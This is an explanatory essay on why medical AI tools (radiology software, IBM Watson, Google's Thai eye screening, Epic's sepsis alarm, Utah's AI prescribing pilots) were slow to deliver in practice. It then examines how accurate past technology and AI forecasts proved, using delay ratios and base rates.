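Researchers have to test driverless cars on the road, but they can test a program that reads medical scans by running it on old images for which doctors have since confirmed the diagnosis. Such programs began to match specialists on some tasks around 2016. Hospitals have been much slower to benefit from them, often because of problems the tests did not cover.

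### Hinton's advice to radiologists

Late in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group had won the 2012 image-recognition contest, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) quotes him as calling it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he allowed ten years at most, a period that ended in the autumn of 2026.

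Hospitals ignored Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. The United States had 36,493 radiologists mainly treating patients in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chart 2. Total number of radiologists mainly providing patient care, 2000–19*. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives 38,306 for 2022, and an economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez puts growth over the last ten years at about 10%. Average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that training programmes offered a record 1,478 places in March, though fewer people applied. A doctor who started the five-year training in 2017 would have finished in 2022 and had no trouble finding work.

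Radiologists have also fallen behind. The trade magazine ITN (2026) reports that the time between a scan and its reading rose by 177% from 2014 to 2024, and by 27% in 2024 alone, for outpatients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists reality is far more complicated* (2026) attributes the growing workload partly to an ageing population and partly to doctors who order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

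A 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, whose first author was the economist David Cutler, disputed that demand is rising. It argued that declining use of imaging had let the country manage without more radiologists. The Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) replies that the article relied on data ending in 2016. Radiologists' professional body founded the institute, which therefore has an interest in the answer, but falling demand is hard to reconcile with the waiting times.

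Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. On narrow image tasks, his prediction came true early. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, CheXNet, a program released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Hinton's advice also assumed that reading images is most of the job, and that a program that beats radiologists on a test will do as well in a hospital. If delivery means that hospitals can manage without new radiologists, the delay ratio is at least 2 for his five-year estimate and has just passed 1 for his ten-year estimate.

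### How much of the job is reading images

A 2012 study that Mousa cites followed radiologists in three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and reviewing scans colleagues had ordered.

If software did all the reading and the other work per scan stayed the same, each scan would take 64% as much of a radiologist's time. A 56% increase in scans would then use up the saving (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). Radiologists became much faster when American hospitals replaced film with digital images, and scans per insured patient rose by a similar amount, 60%, between 2000 and 2008. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. The saving would be larger for them, and they would be easier to replace.

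In 2025 most of the programs also looked for only one finding in one type of scan, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to get through a day. Their accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans they had not been trained on. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labelled surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image. Unusual cases like this are part of the long tail, and they differ slightly from hospital to hospital.

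### Watson at MD Anderson and abroad

In February 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon began selling the technology to hospitals. MD Anderson, a large cancer centre in Houston, hired IBM in 2012 to build software to advise doctors treating leukaemia. It was supposed to read a patient's records, compare them with the medical literature and recommend treatments.

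University of Texas auditors later found that MD Anderson had spent $62 million on its Watson project, and doctors never used the system to treat patients. The auditors examined the contracts and did not judge the technology. Integration was one obstacle, because the pilot drew on the hospital's old record system and in 2016 the hospital switched to a new one that Watson could not use.

The other obstacle was reading the medical records. Researchers on the project reported that Watson extracted clear facts such as the diagnosis correctly 90–96% of the time, but facts that depended on timing, such as the sequence of past treatments, only 63–65% of the time. A cancer doctor needs that sequence to choose the next drug. Language models now read such records far better, using methods published after the project stopped, so this part of the plan probably needed a new idea as well as more integration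 work.

IBM also sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York had trained. A hospital group in Bengaluru compared Watson's advice with its own specialists' decisions for 638 breast cancer patients. Watson and the specialists agreed in 73% of cases at first, and in 93% after the specialists reconsidered the disagreements without knowing which advice was Watson's. At a hospital in Incheon, South Korea, agreement on advanced stomach cancer was only 49%, partly because Korean doctors routinely use a drug that American doctors do not.

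Here the cause was different data, because the program applied New York's habits to patients in other countries. But even high agreement gave hospitals little reason to pay, because a specialist learns nothing when the program agrees and cannot tell who is right when it disagrees. IBM never showed in a trial that patients lived longer with the program's advice, and in 2022 it sold most of its health business.

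### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease is a cleaner test of integration because its accuracy was much better established. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment usually prevents. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. On archived images from the Thai national screening programme, Google's software found 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's human graders found 74%. The researchers included only images clear enough to grade.

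Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then studied what happened when nurses at 11 Thai clinics used the program. They watched screenings and interviewed nurses between November 2018 and August 2019, and published the results in 2020. Before the program arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The program was supposed to answer within minutes.

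In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the program, and it rejected 21% of them as too poor to grade. Pupils need darkness to open wide, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. The designers had sensibly set a high standard for image quality to avoid unreliable grades. But when an image was rejected, nurses had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another hospital, sometimes even when they could see a healthy retina in the blurred photograph.

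Each patient has two eyes, so a 21% rejection rate for photos could affect more than 21% of patients. If rejections were independent, 1 − 0.79², or 38%, of patients would have at least one. But some patients' eyes are hard to photograph, so both of their photos are more likely to be rejected, and the real share was probably between 21% and 38%. The internet connection was also slow. At one clinic it failed for two hours, and the nurses screened 100 people that day instead of 200. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected it to mean an unnecessary journey.

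A different workflow caused the problem, and the remedies were mostly ordinary, such as better photographs, darker rooms and letting a specialist look at the rejected images. In a follow-up study by Google's researchers of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, the program identified 91% of cases needing referral. In 2024 Google licensed the program to companies in Thailand and India, which plan to provide six million free screenings over ten years.

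### Epic's sepsis alarm

By contrast, hundreds of hospitals switched on a program for predicting sepsis from Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, before any outsider had published a large test of it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. The program was easy to start using because it ran inside software the hospitals already owned.

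In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction program covering 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect program 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

At the alarm level the hospital used, the program flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about seven alarms in eight were false. The program missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who did have sepsis, or 67%.

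Epic replied that hospitals have to adjust the alarm level to their own patients. Adjusting it could change the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the drop to 0.63, because that measure doesn't depend on the alarm level. A better explanation is that Epic had trained the program partly on billing codes, which reflect what doctors diagnosed and charged for, while the Michigan team used clinical signs. The program also used antibiotic orders, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. Epic later revised the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own records.

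Hospitals most widely adopted the least accurate of these systems because it was the easiest to install. MYCIN, which had matched specialists in the 1970s, never entered routine use.

### What trials have shown to work

Breast screening has the strongest evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial that began in 2021 randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this routine or to one in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked.

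With the software, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and did 44% less reading. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. The final results, published in January 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that radiologists using the software missed more of the dangerous cancers. The saving in work would be smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

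Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, has also worked. One program checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts the stroke team by phone. Four Houston hospitals introduced it at randomly assigned times, and in a trial of 243 patients the procedure to remove the clot started 11 minutes sooner with the program in use. The program did not have to make the final diagnosis, and a false alarm took only a minute or two of a specialist's time.

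A few programs work without a doctor. One is IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in ordinary clinics and which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018. In a trial of 900 patients it found 87% of cases, and staff got usable images from 96% of patients, partly because they could use drops to widen the pupils. In a later trial with 164 young people, everyone offered the test during a diabetes appointment completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred elsewhere.

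IDx-DR's maker also dealt with liability. Mousa explains that the company promises to compensate clinics for damages caused by the program's errors if they follow the instructions. Payment came more slowly because Medicare had no specific billing code for such tests until 2021. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 US insurance claims for AI eye tests up to mid-2023, though more than 35 million Americans have diabetes.

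### Utah's prescriptions

Utah is testing how much doctors can reduce their role in routine prescribing. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI can choose only from approved topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's plan for these checks.

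| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes more frequent checks, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

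The second condition provides only limited evidence of safety. By the formula used for driverless cars, if none of 600 patients has a serious adverse event, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3 ÷ 600, or one in 200. That may be enough for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be poor evidence for extending the method to heart drugs.

Liability is clearer than in most earlier cases. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming responsibility for harm caused by the AI's output. It is less clear whether federal law permits the pilot. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review.

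Utah's earlier pilot suggests that the checks may loosen slowly. Since January, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch, according to TechTarget. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

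By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests and the AI had completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Most of the work still reached a person, but this doesn't mean the AI was wrong about the other requests, because the pilot was designed to send many of them to doctors.

### Is regulation the real cause?

Some hospital leaders think the technology is ready and rules are preventing its use. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. But Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. A hospital that let software sign its reports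 would risk losing payment and insurance, however accurate the software was.

But regulation doesn't explain the weak results of tools that doctors were free to use. Mousa describes an earlier generation of mammography software, which the FDA approved in 1998. Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 American clinics were using it on about 74% of mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In another trial, specialists using the software found barely half of the cancers, while a second group without it found 68%. Many in the first group seemed to treat the absence of a warning as proof that the image showed no cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

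Regulation did not cause the overly bright rooms in the Thai clinics or the lower accuracy of Epic's sepsis alarm. Stricter regulation might have helped in Epic's case, by requiring an outside test before hundreds of hospitals switched the program on. Some rules exist because of technical weaknesses. For example, the FDA requires software that works alone to detect and reject images it can't read reliably, since a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

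Regulation and liability are therefore a good explanation for why American hospitals keep a radiologist on nearly every scan, but they don't explain well why so many approved tools changed so little. Utah has removed some of the rules, so it can help separate their effect from that of other obstacles. If doctors still handle most of Doctronic's renewals once the state no longer requires them to, the remaining obstacle will be the software or the work surrounding it.

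## Counting the record: how often technology forecasts and projects come good

Several researchers have collected old forecasts and scored every one they could check. Others have compared the budgets and schedules of large projects with the final costs and dates. Success rates for the forecasts range from 14% to 89%, largely because the researchers defined success differently.

### Whether the technology arrived

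In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate. The experts rated cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers best, and human hibernation, cheap missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives worst.

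A score of 45% could be good or bad, depending on how difficult the forecasts were and how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they expected 90–95 of the 100 to come true. His evidence is a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of 1:5 to 5:1 are probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have given each innovation on the main list a probability above 83%. If so, they were far more overconfident than ordinary people taking a quiz, who are right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

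Military forecasts appear to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five American sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. By looser measures, 66 of the 81 (81%) were at least half true, and 72 (89%) pointed in a direction that researchers still found promising. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, summarise the result as "76% or better".

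The scoring rule probably explains much of this success. A forecast counted as true if anyone in any country had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use. That is closer to demonstration than deployment. Kott and Perconti chose the rule because armies often wait for a war before they buy a weapon, and they wanted to score the technology separately from the politics. They also left out forecasts too vague to assess and all technologies that nobody had predicted. Both had held senior posts at the US Army's research laboratory, which uses long-range forecasts to decide what to fund, so they had an interest in finding that such forecasts work.

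Albright's judges and the Army scientists both gave their highest ratings to forecasts about communication and related electronics. Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. In the military set, forecasts about sensors, communication and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

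But forecasters can use a trend to predict a date only if they know what level is enough. When Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast in 1957 that a computer would become chess champion, they could have extended the trend in computer speed, but they had no way of knowing that the winning machine would need to examine positions over 30 million times as fast as the programs of their day.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that half-century with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of new technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts did little or no better than anyone else. Someone who correctly predicts that a machine will work may therefore still be wrong about how it will change the economy.

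### Whether it arrived on time

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast interval on either side of the predicted date, which means a delay ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. For example, a 1990 forecast that a device would appear in 2000 would be successful if the device appeared between 1997 and 2003. A judge who ignored the date could count the same forecast as correct even if the device arrived thirty years late.

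Kott and Perconti found that, under this rule, 38–39% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead in 16 well-known reports. The researchers could establish the outcomes of 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. Of 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. Kahn and Wiener's book had 12 successes out of 32, a somewhat lower rate than Albright's judges found, though this sample also drew on other parts of the book.

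In the new figures, forecasts for more than twenty years ahead were about as accurate as ten-year forecasts, with success rates of 36% and 34% across all subjects. Accuracy varied more by method. Forecasts that extended measured trends were right 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. But all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low figure may reflect one weak panel.

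Both studies also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This seems to conflict with the long delays in fusion, translation and driverless cars. One likely reason is that researchers can calculate an error in years only for events that have happened. If something forecast for 1990 still does not exist, the forecast counts as a failure but is left out of the average delay. Another likely reason is that many of these forecasts came from government agencies and research institutes, which had less to gain from predicting an early date than a company raising money would.

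### Dates for human-level AI

Anyone can check a forecast of an AI test score within a year or two, but forecasts of human-level AI usually look decades ahead. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 published predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s, and reduced each to a single year. The predictions often differed by fifty years, so many had to be badly wrong whatever happened.

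They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16–25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

A spreadsheet error invalidated the comparison between experts and non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the date, and exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority", which roughly meant that they relied on an expert's intuition without further argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were therefore each counted in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

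Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. People working specifically on AGI put it 10–25 years away in 54% of their predictions and more than 75 years away in 8%. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. The groups are small, but the difference is plausible because people who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to make it their career. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that asking such optimists brings the typical date forward by around two decades, and that relying on public statements instead of surveys brings it forward by less than one decade. Both numbers are rough judgements, but they give a reason to discount early dates from people who build the technology, even when those people know the most about it.

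### Estimates made once engineering has begun

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes hard work and money, from "insight", which takes unexpected new ideas. They think people are quite good at predicting how long grind will take. Video games, for example, often come out late but seldom absurdly so. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, still unproved when they wrote in 2012. They argue that a forecast based on grind deserves belief only if the forecaster has shown that no insight is needed, and that people who predict AI from the growth of computing power often skip this step.

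Their argument identifies the weak point of a just-engineering claim, but they are too optimistic about grind, at least when nobody has built the thing before. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, studied 44 North American chemical, oil and mineral plants for RAND, most of them the first to use a new process. They compared companies' cost estimates at five stages with the final cost, after adjusting for inflation and for changes in what the plant was supposed to produce.

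| Stage of estimate | Expected margin of error | Average estimate as a share of final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research and development | ±40% | 49% |
| Second | ±30% | 62% |
| Third | ±20% | 78% |
| Fourth | ±10% | 83% |
| Last | ±5% | 93% |

A plant with an early estimate of $100 million therefore typically cost about $200 million. The estimates were low at every stage, which uncertainty alone wouldn't explain, because high and low guesses would have roughly cancelled out. Most of the variation in accuracy depended on how much of the technology was new, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was, all of which companies could have known early on. Companies often blamed inflation, new regulations, bad weather and strikes, but these were not the main causes.

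More than half of the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up, and plants that handled solid materials had particular trouble. The true record of new processes is probably worse, because the sample includes only plants that companies built.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, checks whether each weapons programme's critical technologies are "mature", meaning that they have already worked in a realistic environment. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) found that programmes that began with mature technologies had increased their development budgets by an average of 2.6% and fallen less than a month behind schedule, while those that began with immature technologies had increased theirs by an average of 32.3% and fallen more than 20 months behind.

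Only 16% of the 62 programmes had started with all their technologies mature, so the good results come from at most about ten programmes, and those may also have been simpler. But programmes that met the Defense Department's own, looser test of maturity had intermediate cost growth, at 8.4%, which is what one would expect if untested parts cause much of the overrun.

Across 27 programmes that the auditors could follow from the start, the average planned development time rose from 98.9 months to 124.6, a delay ratio of 1.26. That ratio is a minimum, because many of the programmes were unfinished. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* report on the 2008 programmes found only 21% on track to meet their original goals for both cost and schedule.

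The Defense Department has since created a faster route that should take five years, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that took it between 2018 and 2025 still started with immature technologies. The average time to deliver a major weapon is now more than 12 years.

Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 large projects, from dams to Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Average cost overruns were 120% for nuclear power stations, 73% for information technology and 39% for railways, but 13% for wind farms and 1% for solar farms. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders soon learn how long each one takes to install, whereas most nuclear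 stations are closer to one-off projects.

About 18% of the information technology projects went over budget by more than 50%, and their average overrun was 447%. A manager who adds the overall average of 73% to every software budget would therefore usually set aside too much, and occasionally far too little.

### Reference-class forecasting

People usually estimate how long a project will take by listing its steps and adding up the time for each, which leaves out whatever they have not thought of. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky called this the inside view. To take the outside view, a planner first sets the plan aside and looks at how long similar projects took, unforeseen problems included.

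Reference-class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, works out how their results varied, and decides where in that range the new project probably belongs. Flyvbjerg describes an early use in 2004, for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters' basic estimate was £255 million. Using data from past British and foreign rail projects, the reviewers estimated that a budget of £357 million (40% higher) would have an even chance of being enough, and a budget of £400 million (57% higher) would have an 80% chance.

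The adjustment does not require anyone to know what will go wrong, but it can still be too small. Edinburgh eventually built one line from parts of two planned routes and opened it in 2014 at a cost of £776 million. The routes differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the final cost was well above what the reviewers had considered cautious.

Armstrong and Sotala point out that Kurzweil used an outside view to predict AI. He grouped it with computer chips, hard drives and networks, all of which had improved exponentially, and concluded that AI would too. A sceptic could group it with nuclear fusion and machine translation and expect decades of delay. Both would be using past cases, but could not determine from the statistics which comparison was right. The method is most useful when people already agree on what the new project resembles, as they do with tram lines.

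### Delay ratios for the earlier cases

The histories of reactors, computers and driverless cars include ten claims that specified a timeframe and eventually came true. The table shows the time each forecaster predicted and the time actually needed.

| Claim | Forecast, years | Actual, years | Delay ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction, 1942 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | On time |
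| Moon landing, 1961 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 0.95 | On time |
| Nuclear submarine at sea, about 1950 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | On time |
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.2 | Late; the plutonium design needed a missing idea |
| Driverless cars on the road, General Motors, 2008 | 11 | 12.8 | 1.2 | Late; deep learning is a disputed missing idea |
| Driverless cars for ordinary people, Google, 2012 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 1.5 | Late; the same dispute |
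| Laser fusion with more energy out than laser light in, 2009 | 3.5 | 13.7 | 3.9 | Late |
| Computer chess champion, 1957 | 10 | 39.5 | 4 | Late |
| Chip production with extreme ultraviolet light, 2001 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | Late |
| Machine translation, 1954 | 3–5 | 62 | 12–21 | Needed a missing idea |

In November 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, 39.5 years later, which is about four times as long as they had allowed. The ratio would be 3.1 if the test were beating a grandmaster in a tournament, which a program did in 1988. If the test were holding the official world title, the prediction would still be unfulfilled.

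How late the translation forecast looks depends even more on which milestone counts as delivery. In January 1954, Léon Dostert suggested that machine translation was three to five years away. If delivery means Google's switch to neural networks in 2016, it took 62 years, which is 12.4 times his longer estimate and 20.7 times his shorter one. Against the five-year estimate, the ratio falls to about 10 for Google's statistical service of 2006, 4.6 for Canada's translated weather bulletins of 1977, and 1.8 for the crude system installed in Italy in 1963. The 2016 milestone is a fair test of what many people expected, but a harsh one for Dostert, who had promised success only in "important areas" of several languages.

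Another eleven claims from the same histories have passed their dates without coming true.

| Unfulfilled claim | Minimum delay ratio, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tesla, more than a million robotaxis, 2019 | 4.5 |
| General Motors, large city robotaxi service, 2017 | 4.3 |
| Cyc learning mainly by reading, 1984 | 4 |
| Controlled fusion energy, 1955 | 3.5 |
| ITER's first operation, 2006 | 2.0 |
| AI outperforming radiologists so that hospitals need no new ones, 2016 (five-year version) | 2 |
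| Ford, cars without steering wheels in a ride service, 2016 | 1.9 |
| Lyft, most rides autonomous, 2016 | 1.9 |
| Waymo, up to a million trips a day, 2018 | 1.8 |
| Helion, net electricity from Polaris, 2021 | 1.6 |
| SPARC's first operation, about 2018 | 1.2 |

The median delay ratio of the ten fulfilled claims is about 1.35. The median for all 21 claims, including the unfulfilled ones, is at least 1.9. Three of the 21 were fulfilled by their date, and five (24%) were fulfilled within the 30% margin that Fye and colleagues allowed.

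These 21 claims were selected rather than randomly sampled, and most are famous, which makes them untypical. Seven concern driverless cars and five concern fusion, so a difficulty common to one field counts several times. Forecasts that were too pessimistic are also missing, because a ratio can't be calculated without a date. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for example, gave no date when he said that machine translation would never approach the quality of human translators. Brooks did give one when he said in 2018 that a taxi service like Waymo's in San Francisco would not exist before 2032, but it took less than half that time.

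The choice of reference class can change a forecast by years. Suppose a company promises a new machine in six years. Applying the ratio from the 27 weapons programmes, 1.26, gives an estimate of about seven and a half years, while the median of the 21 famous claims gives at least eleven. A forecaster would have to decide whether the promise is more like a defence contractor's schedule for a funded programme or an executive's description of the future to investors.

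### Which base rates survive

Muehlhauser looked for studies of how accurate long-range forecasts are and concluded that it is hard to learn much from any of the studies he found. He says those by Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti have many of the same problems.

Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to score. A forecaster in 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying how accurate they had to be. Another forecast from that year, which Mullins tried to score, was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although American soldiers had been using the bazooka since 1942. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right statistics. In Mullins's study, more than 40% of the assessable forecasts went unscored for lack of time or information.

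Forecasters also seldom said how sure they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is an excellent result for someone who gave each a 50% chance and a terrible one for someone who gave each 90%. The researchers had no good way to measure how difficult a forecast was, either. Anyone can score well by predicting that computers will get faster, so a fair test would compare the experts with an ordinary person or a simple trend line from the same year. Muehlhauser found no convincing comparison of this kind.

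He adds that most forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers, and that few studies could show why some methods did better than others. Finally, he objects that old forecasts may differ too much from the ones people need today. This matters for AI because most of the scored forecasts concerned other subjects and came from people who were not building the technology.

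These problems rule out a single base rate, but some wide ranges are still useful. About 45–80% of specific technology forecasts come true in some form by the forecast date. The share is higher when scoring is generous and in fields, such as computing hardware, that follow a steady trend. About 15–40% come true close to the forecast date. Once a government or company is paying for the engineering, delays in the American weapons data average about a quarter of the planned time, and almost nothing if every important part has already worked in realistic conditions. Early cost estimates for a first-of-a-kind plant should be roughly doubled.

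A claim that only engineering remains implies that no new idea is needed. None of the studies recorded how often late technologies turned out to need one. Among the 21 famous claims, machine translation, fusion, Cyc and the plutonium atomic bomb clearly did. The bomb was only six months late because its builders found the idea quickly. The other three have the longest delays of the 21, each more than thirty years.

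## 2016 to 2026: forecasts about language models and agents, checked against outcomes

Pessimistic forecasts about technology seldom include a date, but forecasts about AI are an exception. Since the late 1990s, people have estimated when AI would succeed at particular games, exams and research problems, or how likely it was to succeed, and AI systems have reached many of these goals well ahead of the forecasts.

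### Go

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. In May 2014, the French programmer Rémi Coulom guessed it would take ten more years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Lee had expected to lose at most one game. Hut's and Coulom's forecasts both have a delay ratio of about 0.2, meaning the actual wait was about a fifth of the predicted one.

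Coulom was an expert on computer Go. In 2006 he had published the search method that AlphaGo later used, which plays out many possible continuations and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. Go programs still lacked a good way to judge a position. DeepMind trained one neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to suggest moves, then improved it by making it play against itself. DeepMind used the resulting games to train a second network to estimate who was winning.

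Researchers already had all these techniques in 2014, but nobody had yet combined them with enough computing power. The claim that Go needed only engineering would have been right then, but wrong in 1997, nine years before Coulom's search method.

### School mathematics

In 2021 a group that included Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The best language model solved 6.9% of them. The group calculated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (adjustable weights) to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would probably require new algorithms.

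Steinhardt then paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four years. They expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by June 2025 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). He found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022 Google published Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters that scored 50.3%, roughly what the forecasters had expected for June 2025. Google had taken an existing language model, trained it further on mathematical text, made it write out its steps, and chosen the most common answer from many attempts.

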